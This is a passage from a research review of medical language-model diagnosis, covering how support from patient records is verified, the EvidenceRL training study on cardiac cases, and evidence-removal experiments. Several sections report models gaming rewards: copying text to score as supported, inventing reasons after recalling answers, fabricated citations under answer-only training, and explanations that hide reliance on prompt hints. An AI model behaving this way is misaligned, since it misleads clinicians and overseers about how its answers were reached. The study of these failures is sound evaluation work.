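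During training, Tamo and colleagues measured correctness with a test that needs less computation than the judge. The test converts the names of two diagnoses into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and counts the diagnoses as a match if the lists are similar enough. They compared it with the judge on 24,896 answers. Its precision was 98.0%, meaning the judge also accepted nearly all the matches it accepted. Its recall was 58.0%, meaning it missed 42% of the matches the judge accepted.

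High precision matters most for training, because it means that the models were rarely rewarded for wrong answers. But the low recall means that the number of answers counted as correct depends heavily on the matching method. These figures imply that the judge accepted about half of the answers, while the test used in training accepted fewer than a third. The published outcome counts use the judge. The training test would have classified many more of the same answers as evidence-misled or hallucinated.

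Both checks compare one program with another, so they can't show whether a cardiologist would assign the same labels.

### Verifiers that fill in the gaps

Many researchers use a large language model instead of an NLI model to check support. Large language models handle long texts and medical synonyms better, but their medical knowledge can lead them to assess whether a claim is true instead of whether the given text supports it.

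Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this outside medicine in *INTEGROUND*. They gave verifiers claims that require several pieces of evidence, with either the complete set, the complete set plus distractions, part of the set, or a set that didn't establish the claim. For the claim that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer, the only evidence in the incomplete version was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both answered that this was enough.

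On basic science claims like this one, GPT-4o correctly rejected incomplete evidence 34.4% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 16.8%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.9%, and two NLI models scored 79.4% and 83.5%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models tend to fill gaps from their own knowledge. A simple bias toward saying yes wouldn't explain why all six language models rejected incomplete evidence at least 84% of the time on a set of harder, multi-step questions, whose answers they were probably less likely to know already. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

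The NLI models had the opposite weakness. On claims from Wikipedia, they classified complete evidence as sufficient only 46% and 55% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

*MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking medical answers, describes similar errors in medicine. In one example, the evidence explained what the liver enzyme AST does but didn't give its normal range. The right label was "uncertain," but the language models chose "partially supported." They also sometimes missed support because the claim and the evidence used different names for the same disease.

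These errors affect the four outcomes unevenly. A verifier can fill a gap most easily when the claim is true, so gap-filling mainly mislabels knowledge-based correct diagnoses as evidence-based. An overly strict NLI model makes the opposite error. Two studies could therefore report quite different shares of knowledge-based correct diagnoses for the same answers, only because they used different verifiers.

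The rules Xia used avoid this problem, but they require a list of the right passages in advance, which is practical for test questions but not for most patient records.

### Full and partial support

The four outcomes treat support as yes or no, but evidence often supports only part of a statement. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan et al., 2025) scores support as 0, 0.5 or 1 for this reason, and cites earlier work in which evidence only partly supported 62.4% of medical claims. Anyone sorting answers into supported and unsupported has to decide where to put the partly supported ones.

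Counting partial support can change the result substantially. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and gave them relevant sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to back each claim with an exact quotation. A language-model judge then read only the question, each claim and its quotations. Among claims with at least one accurate quotation, the share judged fully supported ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. When partial support also counted, every model scored at least 83%, and most scored above 98%.

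Claude Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 99.7% of its quoted claims but fully supported only 37.8%. In one answer, it advised starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the recommendation to take aspirin but not when to start. Most of the claims that weren't fully supported likewise added a detail missing from the quotation. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, found the same weakness in summaries of clinical trials, where a human annotator gave the models their worst marks for claims that went beyond the trial data.

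Usually the missing detail was somewhere in the guideline. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the sections each model had been given for passages covering the unsupported details, and checked that the passages were genuine. When these passages were counted, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims that had not been fully supported therefore had support in the supplied evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. A grader who counts only the quotation as evidence will find far fewer supported claims than one who counts the whole section. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that covered every part of a claim, full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

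Two of this study's authors labeled 70 claims without seeing the judge's answers, and they agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6%. That is reassuring, although the sample was small and neither annotator was independent of the project. Grok 4.3 was a stricter judge, and the range fell to between 24.0% and 65.9%, but GPT-5 mini still came first and Kimi K3 last. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge therefore seem more reliable than any single percentage.

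*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* applies a stricter standard, requiring a model to collect *all* the evidence that distinguishes the correct diagnosis from the alternatives. It calls a correct diagnosis made without all of this evidence "hallucinated reasoning," and reports this in about 7% of one model's cases. In this report's terms, those diagnoses are at worst knowledge-based correct, and a grader who accepted partial evidence would call many of them evidence-based correct.

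### How rarely researchers measure support

Most studies of medical RAG don't test whether the retrieved evidence supports the output. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of health-care systems that use retrieval, all published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 41 tested for this support, and 22 of those checked individual claims, sentences or citations. The 116 that didn't test for it may report how often their systems were right, but sorting their answers into the four outcomes would require going back to the evidence and grading it.

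Safeguards on the grading are also uncommon. Language models served as judges in 41 studies, and only 15 of those reported any measure to control the judge's biases. Of the 94 studies that used human graders, 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Only 9 of the 157 studies tested how a system handles conflicting evidence.

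## What did a study of 1,000 cardiac cases find when it counted the outcomes?

Tamo and colleagues developed EvidenceRL, a method for training language models to give correct diagnoses that the patient's record supports. They counted the outcomes for models with and without this training on 1,000 cardiac patients. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, improved the most, with its share of correct diagnoses rising from 44% to 70%. Its hallucinated diagnoses fell by three-quarters, but its evidence-misled diagnoses fell by less than a third. After training, the record appeared to support the model's reasoning in about four in five of its remaining errors.

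### The patients and their records

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *MIMIC-IV-Ext Cardiac Disease*, assembled 4,761 hospital records of patients whose main diagnosis was one of 20 heart conditions. Tamo and colleagues used 3,700 of the records for training and another 1,000 for testing. Heart failure and heart attacks account for 59% of the main diagnoses, and listing heart failure, heart attack and chronic ischemic heart disease for every patient would include the main diagnosis about 72% of the time. A model can therefore become more accurate just by learning which diagnoses are common. Tamo and colleagues don't report how such a list would score, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain in accuracy came from reading the records better.

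The supplied evidence is mainly the patient's own record, including the complaint, history, physical exam, imaging, heart-catheter findings and ECG reports. The history comes from the discharge report, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so it may hint at the diagnosis even though the researchers deleted the sections that state it. Methods can also use retrieval, in which a search program adds the three closest matches from 822,861 cardiology passages to the prompt, but only Self-RAG, one of the six methods in the study, depends on it. An evidence-misled diagnosis here therefore usually means that the patient's record, rather than a retrieved passage, seemed to support a wrong diagnosis.

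### Working out the missing share

Tamo and colleagues sort diagnoses into the six cells described earlier, but their results table has no column for grounded errors, the cell that corresponds to evidence-misled diagnoses. It has columns for the evidence-based, hallucination and lucky-guess cells, plus a "weak" column that combines the two cells with weak support. Because the six cells add up to 100%, subtraction gives the missing share. For Llama-3.2-3B without any training:

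grounded errors = 100 − 31.8 − 11.6 − 16.5 − 6.2 = 33.9%

The table also gives each model's faithfulness, the share of its correct diagnoses that are evidence-based. Llama-3.2-3B has a faithfulness of 72.5%, so 31.8 / 0.725 = 43.9% of all its diagnoses were correct. It follows that 5.9% were correct with weak support and 10.6% were wrong with weak support, which completes the four outcomes. These derived shares, here and below, are this report's calculations, and rounding could put them off by a tenth of a point or so.

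A second test in the same study used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Its table reports accuracy directly, which makes it possible to check the method. Llama-3.3-70B's evidence-based share of 50.4% and faithfulness of 61.5% imply an accuracy of 82.0%, and the table reports 82.1%. The calculated and reported figures agree to within rounding in 11 of the table's 12 rows. The exception is the trained Llama-3.2-3B, for which the calculation gives 47.4% and the table has 50.4%, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint. The legal results also confirm that the weak column includes wrong answers. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B's evidence-based, weak and lucky-guess shares add up to 69.3%, but it got only 42.7% of the questions right.

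### Eight models without training

All eight models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't describe today's strongest models. Here each model worked only from the patient's record.

| Model | Evidence-based correct | Knowledge-based correct | Evidence-misled | Hallucinated | Share of correct diagnoses with support |
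|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.8% | 12.1% | 33.9% | 22.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 28.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 17.1% | 24.1% | 15.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% | 56.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39.1% | 22.9% | 23.2% | 14.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 24.9% | 37.0% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
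| GPT-oss-120B | 30.8% | 27.0% | 21.4% | 20.8% | 53.3% |

Larger models were usually more accurate, but their correct diagnoses were usually no better supported by the record. Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, scored 51.3 on F1, compared with 37.0 for the smaller model. The record supported nearly the same share of correct diagnoses for both models, and a much smaller share for the middle-sized Llama-3.1-8B. (One sentence in the paper gives Llama-3.1-8B's F1 as 56.6%, but that is its faithfulness. Its F1 was 38.2.) The Gemma models followed the same pattern. GPT-oss was the only family in which the larger model's correct diagnoses were better supported, and even these were less well supported than those of the smallest Llama and Gemma models.

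A model whose reasoning rarely matches the record will have few evidence-misled diagnoses whatever its accuracy, so a low evidence-misled share isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-oss-20B has the lowest share in the table, but the checker found support for only 41% of its diagnoses, right or wrong, compared with 66% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Retrieval and voting

The next table compares all six methods on Llama-3.2-3B.

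| Method | Evidence-based correct | Knowledge-based correct | Evidence-misled | Hallucinated | Evidence-misled share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.8% | 12.1% | 33.9% | 22.2% | 60% |
| Self-RAG | 26.0% | 17.6% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 49% |
| Self-consistency | 33.6% | 13.2% | 34.2% | 19.0% | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.3% | 20.3% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 51% |
| Preference training on support alone | 37.9% | 8.2% | 39.2% | 14.7% | 73% |
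| EvidenceRL | 61.6% | 8.8% | 24.0% | 5.6% | 81% |

In this study, Self-RAG and self-consistency change how a model is used but not its parameters. *Self-RAG* (2023) originally described training a model to write special tokens that signal when it needs to retrieve something and whether a passage supports its answer. Tamo and colleagues only prompt an ordinary model to do something similar. The model lists five diagnoses, rates its confidence in each and flags any that need more evidence. If it flags any, a search program retrieves three passages and the model rewrites the whole list. The results therefore don't show how a model trained in the original way would perform.

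With this method, Llama-3.2-3B made fewer evidence-based correct diagnoses and more hallucinated ones. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages brought in confusing information. The scoring may also have contributed. Under their retrieval prompt, the diagnosing model has to explain which criteria from the passages the patient meets, but the NLI model receives only one passage or section at a time alongside the history, so it may miss support for reasoning that draws on several. Gemma-3-4B's evidence-based share, however, rose from 35.1% to 39.2% with the same method.

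Self-consistency has the model answer ten times and keeps the diagnoses that come up most often. It made little difference to Llama-3.2-3B. Voting favors the diagnoses that a model already tends to give, and the program chooses the explanation for each diagnosis by length, not by how well the record supports it.

### Imitating good answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. To get the examples, Tamo and colleagues had all eight models diagnose the training patients and kept the answers in which at least two of the top three diagnoses were correct and supported. This gave them 4,534 examples from 2,634 patients.

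Llama-3.2-3B's diagnostic accuracy rose from 43.9% to 61.6%, and it had the fewest evidence-misled diagnoses of any method. But many of the additional correct diagnoses lacked support. Lucky guesses, in which the diagnosis is right but the record contradicts the reasoning, rose from 6.2% to 12.2%. Tamo and colleagues think the model learned the form of a good answer without learning how findings relate to a diagnosis. That would make sense, since the examples show which diagnoses are common and how a good explanation sounds, and both are easier to imitate than the inference from one patient's findings.

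The larger Gemma models got worse on both measures. Gemma-3-27B's average support score fell from 37.1 to 1.2, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its F1 score fell from 52.2 to 36.6, although the paper's text describes the F1 score as similar.

Research outside medicine offers other explanations for the loss of support. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three general training sets depended on text supplied in the prompt, so models might learn to give that text less weight. The second explanation fits poorly here because every example came with a patient's record.

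The comparison may also be unfair to supervised fine-tuning because of a length limit. Tamo and colleagues allowed each fine-tuning example at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, for both the record and five paragraphs of reasoning. The limits for their other two training methods were at least four times as high. If the software cut off long examples, the model was trained on incomplete records or incomplete answers.

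### Preferring supported answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the model's original probabilities as the baseline. *Context-DPO* (2024) used it to make models more faithful to the text in the prompt. Tamo and colleagues built a medical version. For each training patient, they collected responses from eight models and paired the response that had the highest support score with the one that had the lowest. They kept 2,292 pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.7, and did not consider which diagnoses were correct when choosing them.

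This training moved diagnoses from unsupported to supported without making many more of them correct. The correct share rose only from 43.9% to 46.1%, while evidence-misled diagnoses rose from 33.9% to 39.2%, the highest share of any method. This is to be expected, because a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis can easily be the preferred answer. The paper attributes the improvement in faithfulness mainly to fewer correct predictions, but its published figures imply slightly more correct ones.

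Preference training produced more evidence-based correct diagnoses than EvidenceRL on two Gemma models (47.6% versus 42.4% on Gemma-3-4B, and 48.5% versus 44.4% on Gemma-3-27B). It also left the share of evidence-misled diagnoses about five percentage points higher on each. The comparison is imperfect, as Tamo and colleagues acknowledge, because the preferred answer could come from any of the eight models, so a small model was learning partly from stronger ones.

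### Rewarding correctness and support together

EvidenceRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model writes eight responses for each patient, and a program gives each response a reward:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × (support + 1) / 2

Format is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 if not. Correctness is the fraction of the top three diagnoses that match the patient's codes. Support is the average NLI score of the reasoning for those three diagnoses, from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts support on the same 0-to-1 scale as the other parts, and the 2 in front doubles its weight. The program then subtracts the average reward of the eight responses from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes responses with a positive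 result more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

Tamo and colleagues also trained three models without the support part of the reward, which helps separate the effects of its two parts. Average support is again on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model and measure | Plain reasoning | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
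| Llama-3.2-3B, F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, average support | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, average support | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, average support | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The correctness reward produced all of the gain in accuracy. Adding the support reward improved support considerably but lowered F1 by 3 to 5 points. Tamo and colleagues call this drop small, which is reasonable for Llama-3.2-3B, whose F1 had risen by 20 points. But the two Gemma models lost more than half of their F1 gain.

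Rewarding correctness alone also improved support a little in all three models, which doesn't always happen. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found that fabricated citations nearly doubled under such training, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that good performance did not guarantee reasoning faithful to the retrieved text. The models in both of those studies search for their own evidence, whereas the models here are given the record in the prompt.

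### Why supported errors remain

Because EvidenceRL adds the parts of the reward together, a wrong diagnosis can still earn most of it. Suppose one response lists three wrong diagnoses with an average support score of 0.9, and another lists three correct ones with a score of −0.2. The first earns 1 + 0 + 1.9 = 2.9 and the second earns 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, so training favors the wrong diagnoses. Such cases may be rare, since a correct diagnosis is usually easier to support. But even when a model can't identify the correct diagnosis, it earns a higher reward if it supports a wrong one well.

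A reward can avoid this by multiplying instead of adding. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, train a model that investigates simulated patients, and their reward depends on *c*, the share of the available image-based tests for which the model obtained a specialist's report:

reward = correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √*c*)

A correct diagnosis earns 0.55 if the model obtained a quarter of the reports and 0.10 if it obtained none. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the model obtained. The formula rewards collecting evidence but doesn't test whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues don't count evidence-misled diagnoses, so it is unclear whether their design would reduce them.

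EvidenceRL reduced Llama-3.2-3B's hallucinated diagnoses from 222 to 56 per 1,000 and its evidence-misled ones from 339 to 240. Supported diagnoses were also more likely to be correct after training (72%, up from 48%). But support became less useful for telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Before training, the checker found support for 72.5% of correct diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones. Afterward, it found support for 87.5% and 81%. A cardiologist would probably notice problems that the checker misses, but Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative even when the conclusion is wrong.

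Other models improved less. EvidenceRL reduced the rate of evidence-misled diagnoses from 23.2% to 19.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed it for Gemma-3-27B. The rate rose from 23.4% to 29.3% for Gemma-3-4B and from 21.1% to 23.9% for Gemma-3-12B. In all five trained models, evidence-misled diagnoses made up a larger share of errors after training than before.

On the bar exam questions, wrong answers with supported reasoning became more common in all four models that received the training. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 6.8% to 22.2%, while its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%. The model was a success by the study's own measures, because its faithfulness more than doubled and its lucky guesses fell from 12.8% to 4.3% (misprinted as 43.3% in the paper's text). The checker compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with a legal passage known to be relevant, so in many of the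 wrong answers with supported reasoning, the model may have restated the rule accurately and then misapplied it. The numbers are small, however. The paper reports 173 test questions, but the percentages fit 117, which would mean an increase from 8 questions to 26.

Models can also satisfy a reward for support by copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer general questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. Copied sentences almost always count as supported, so the reward favors copying. Llama-3.2-3B's share of copied words rose from 40% to 49%. Among the sentences it wrote itself, the unsupported share fell from 25% to 17%, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement. Tamo and colleagues didn't measure copying. Some copying is legitimate in their study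 because the prompt asks for exact values from the record, and the correctness reward encourages models to do more than copy. Still, part of the improvement in support may come from restating the record more closely rather than from better inference.

### Relying on reliable evidence

Tamo and colleagues note, among other limits, that their study covers only two fields. They say EvidenceRL would need testing on new patients, regulatory review and human oversight before anyone used it in a clinic.

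The method's most serious limit, as mentioned earlier, is that it assumes the evidence is reliable. If another patient's scan report ended up in the record, reasoning that followed the report could score higher than reasoning that questioned it. The correctness reward might counteract this during training, when the right diagnosis is known, but nothing does so once the model is in use.

Training on good evidence may make a model easier to mislead. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned five models on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents attached to each question. In some training runs all eight documents came from the question's field, and in others none did. Models trained with relevant documents did better than the others when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse when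 there were no documents, and worse still when the documents supported a wrong answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to EvidenceRL, which also rewards correct answers. Tamo and colleagues didn't test their trained models on records with false information, so the higher rate of supported diagnoses doesn't show that the models would handle such records safely.

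## Do models override sound evidence with what they remember?

To learn whether a model ignores sound evidence, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. These experiments suggest that recent models usually follow a text that states the answer plainly, and that memory matters most when the text doesn't contain the answer. Models often give correct answers that their evidence doesn't support, but in many of these cases the evidence was missing, so the model had nothing to override. Training that rewards only correct answers makes a model depend less on its evidence.

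### Correct predictions about symptoms nobody mentioned

Each of the 87 predictions in *EviDial* concerns one symptom in one person. A model reads an interview and predicts whether the person has, for example, trouble sleeping. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the person's score on a standard depression scale. If nobody mentioned sleep in the interview, a prediction of "no trouble sleeping" may well be correct even though nothing in the text supports it.

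The benchmark measures such predictions in two ways. The *unsupported-correct rate* is the number of correct predictions made without sufficient evidence, divided by the number of predictions requested. *Hit caliber* is the same number divided by the number of correct predictions, so a high value is bad despite the name. Each model got 52 predictions right, and about four in five of those lacked sufficient evidence. GPT-5-mini had 42 such predictions, which gives an unsupported-correct rate of 48% and a hit caliber of 81%. Readers need both measures because a model can lower its unsupported-correct rate just by answering less often.

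Requiring the models to give a decisive quotation for each prediction, and to check that it was about the right person and period, barely helped. Hit caliber went from 81% to 79% for GPT-5-mini and from 83% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An instruction can't supply a quotation that isn't in the interview, but both models still answered more than 80% of the questions.

A *sufficiency gate* made more difference. With the gate, a model judges whether the interview contains enough information and declines to answer if it doesn't. The published rates imply the following counts without and with the gate.

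| Model | Predictions made | Correct | Correct with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82 → 30 | 52 → 26 | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83 → 59 | 52 → 45 | 10 → 10 |
| Qwen-Plus | 69 → 37 | 52 → 28 | 9 → 7 |

The gate removed many unsupported predictions and kept most of the supported ones. But the models then answered only 34% to 68% of the questions, and 69% to 78% of their remaining correct answers still lacked sufficient evidence. Some of the lost coverage doesn't matter to a doctor, because a model should decline to answer when, for example, nobody asked the patient about sleep.

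Language models made the judgments of sufficiency, and they are not very good at it. When the researchers altered interviews so that they knew the right judgment in advance, individual models got it right 4% to 28% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for people. The main finding still held when people did the labeling. Two people labeled 120 items without seeing the models' judgments, and a third settled their disagreements. The average hit caliber fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

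These counts are limited by how often the interviews contained sufficient evidence, which depended heavily on their source. Across the whole benchmark, the text was sufficient for 74% of the items from a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews and 2% of those from a set of English ones. *EviDial* explicitly makes no claim about whether the models ignored their evidence.

### Ways to change the evidence

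The override calculation showed that we can't tell from outcome totals alone whether models override sound evidence with what they remember. An experimenter can learn more by asking a model the same question twice and changing only the evidence.

To test whether a model overrides evidence with what it remembers, the experimenter has to give it evidence that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Removing the evidence shows only whether the model could have answered without it. Substituting irrelevant text shows this too, and also whether the model is easily distracted.

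### When only the final answer earns a reward

Chen and colleagues tested MedAgent-R1 on exam questions after removing the evidence it had retrieved. The model has 7 billion parameters and searches guidelines, a database of medical facts and journal abstracts before answering. The researchers compared three versions. The first was trained only to imitate good examples. The other two started from that version and added reinforcement learning, one with a reward for correct answers alone and the other with a reward that also required support for the answer. On 800 questions, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions or with a note that the search had found nothing relevant.

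| Version | Accuracy with its own passages | With irrelevant passages | With no passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Rewarded for correct and supported answers | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

The answer-only version clearly depends less on what it retrieves. Irrelevant passages lowered its score by 5.2 points, compared with 16.6 points for the version trained for support. The exact drops are uncertain because the first column's figures are identical to the averages on four larger exam sets and may not come from the same 800 questions. The other two columns do share their questions, and in those the answer-only version is ahead by 11 to 13 points.

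Chen and colleagues conclude that the answer-only version largely ignores its evidence. That is slightly too strong, since it still scored almost 7 points lower without passages. The behavior is also hard to call a harmful override, because a careful reader would also ignore a passage about the wrong question, and nobody gave the model a sound passage that contradicted its memory. With their own passages, the two versions were about equally accurate, so relying on memory did little to reduce the answer-only version's accuracy on these exams. It would probably do more harm on a question whose answer had changed since training.

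The version trained for support has the opposite weakness. Without passages, it did worse than the version that had only imitated examples. Whether a hospital would accept that might depend on how reliable its search program is.

A reward for correct answers could produce this difference. During training, the model writes eight attempts at each question. In some, it works through the retrieved passages, and in others it recalls the answer and adds reasons afterward. Both kinds of attempt earn the same reward if the answer is right, even if the reasons are invented. Recall is shorter and often works on exam questions, so training makes it more common.

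In one of the paper's examples, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes had a heart attack two years earlier. Both reinforcement-trained versions correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin. The answer-only version did one search, which supported one of the three claims in its explanation. The other two claims came from memory. One was that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other version did three searches, found the trial and correctly gave 38% as the figure for deaths. Both responses would get the same reward if only the answer were scored.

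To prevent this, Chen and colleagues made credit for a correct answer depend on support:

reward = correctness × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + smaller terms for searching

If every claim cites a passage that supports it, according to an NLI model, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average support score. If any claim fails, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5. Without the reward's search terms, a correct answer with an average support score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.45, a wrong answer with the same support gets 0.45, and a correct answer with one unsupported claim gets −0.25. So this reward, like the one in EvidenceRL, can be higher for a well-supported wrong answer than for a poorly supported correct one.

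Training with the full reward reduced unsupported claims. The share of claims that lacked a citation or cited a passage that didn't support them was 16.5% after imitation, 31.8% after training on answers alone and 4.7% with the full reward. Removing only the gate from the reward raised the share to 12.8%. A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that their reward can enforce only that the cited passages support the claims, not that the model uses those passages. The experiment with irrelevant passages suggests that use increased as well, at least in the model tested.

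### The same prompt with and without the evidence

Patients with the same disease resemble one another, so a model can write a plausible summary of a patient's results without reading them. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, a 2026 conference paper, Gonehal, Wen and Novey tested for this with 119 lung cancer cases. They gave four models the same prompts with and without the evidence, which combined pathology, gene activity and clinical data. Another language model then checked the models' claims.

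The index is the share of a model's hallucination that disappears when it receives the evidence:

index = (hallucination without evidence − hallucination with evidence) / hallucination without evidence

If a model made 80 unsupported claims without the evidence and 20 with it, the index would be 0.75. The four models scored from 0.336 to 0.984 on the index, but their shares of supported claims with the evidence varied much less, from 81.9% to 93.2%. Models with similar support scores can therefore differ greatly in how much the evidence changes what they write.

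A low index can have two causes. A model may write much the same thing with or without the evidence, which would suggest that it relies on memory. Or it may decline to answer when the evidence is missing, which leaves little hallucination to remove. To distinguish these, Gonehal and colleagues measured how similar a model's outputs were with and without the evidence. GPT-5.4-mini had a low index but only 3.2% overlap, so they attribute its score to appropriate refusal.

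Gonehal and colleagues also argue that the index reverses the safety ranking that support alone would give, but this is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 93.2% of its claims supported, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had 81.9%. Without evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases and the Gemini 3 Flash preview in 91.5%. A model that invents more without evidence can get a higher index because there is more hallucination for the evidence to remove, but that hardly makes it safer. The index is more useful for measuring dependence on evidence than for measuring safety.

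### Removing findings from a case

Experimenters can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by deleting one finding that a model says led to its diagnosis and asking again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Their *Causal Faithfulness Score* is the share of the named concepts whose removal changes the answer, so a model whose answer changes for three of the five concepts scores 0.60.

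The average was 0.233, a little over one concept in five. It was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

A model can score 0 without having memorized the case. The invented man with the aortic dissection has tearing pain, unequal blood pressures and a widened aorta on his X-ray. A model that diagnosed him entirely from these findings might still answer "dissection" after losing any one of them, and so score 0, because the other two would be enough. This may be part of why correct answers score lower, since questions with several clues are also easier to get right. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that leftover clues can distort the score.

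Some answers also change by chance. When the researchers asked the unchanged questions ten times, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, and the score doesn't subtract these chance changes. Models tended to score higher on questions they answered less consistently. If their wrong answers were less stable than their right ones, that could explain some of the gap between 0.398 and 0.212.

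Removing several findings together gets around the problem of leftover clues. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, split each case into six or eight findings and showed five small open-weight models every combination of them. For each combination, they measured the *margin*, meaning how strongly the model preferred one diagnosis over its closest rival. They then calculated how much findings mattered jointly. For two findings, the formula is:

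interaction = margin with both − margin with the first only − margin with the second only + margin with neither

Suppose the margin for dissection is 4.0 with both the blood pressures and the X-ray, 0.5 with the blood pressures alone, 1.0 with the X-ray alone and −1.0 with neither. The interaction is 4.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5, so together the findings add more than the sum of their separate effects. On the largest set of cases, testing findings one at a time captured only 18% of the interaction strength that Liao and colleagues found by varying up to three at once, which is a good reason to interpret scores based on single removals cautiously.

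In each of the five models, 87% to 90% of the interaction strength in these cases made medical sense, coming from findings that plausibly supported the diagnosis or from conflict between competing diagnoses. The labels were automatic, but five medically trained reviewers checked 130 strong interactions, including 70 from these two groups, and judged none of the 70 invalid.

The reviewers judged 11 of the 130 interactions invalid. All 11 came from a group of 20 in which the absence of a finding had increased support for a diagnosis. In one, "no recent travel" made a model favor Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Because Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious interactions in the sample, 11 in 130 should not be read as an overall error rate.

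A strange interaction doesn't necessarily determine the diagnosis, either. In one case, information about the skin seemed to support hernia, but removing it made the model favor hernia more. In another, deleting a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, made BioMistral-7B stop ranking that disease first. Family history is relevant evidence, but the model may have given the disease's name too much weight. Here the model used the record and a learned association together, so it would be misleading to ask which one it used.

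These models had at most 8 billion parameters and chose from a list of diagnoses, but their choices responded to the patient's findings, usually in a sensible direction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small medical models mostly ignore the record. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for closed-source models, whose written reasoning steps often had no causal effect on their answers to medical questions. But the same models readily adopted hints placed in the prompt without acknowledging them. An explanation can therefore misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when the answer came from the prompt rather than memory.

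### When the text contradicts memory

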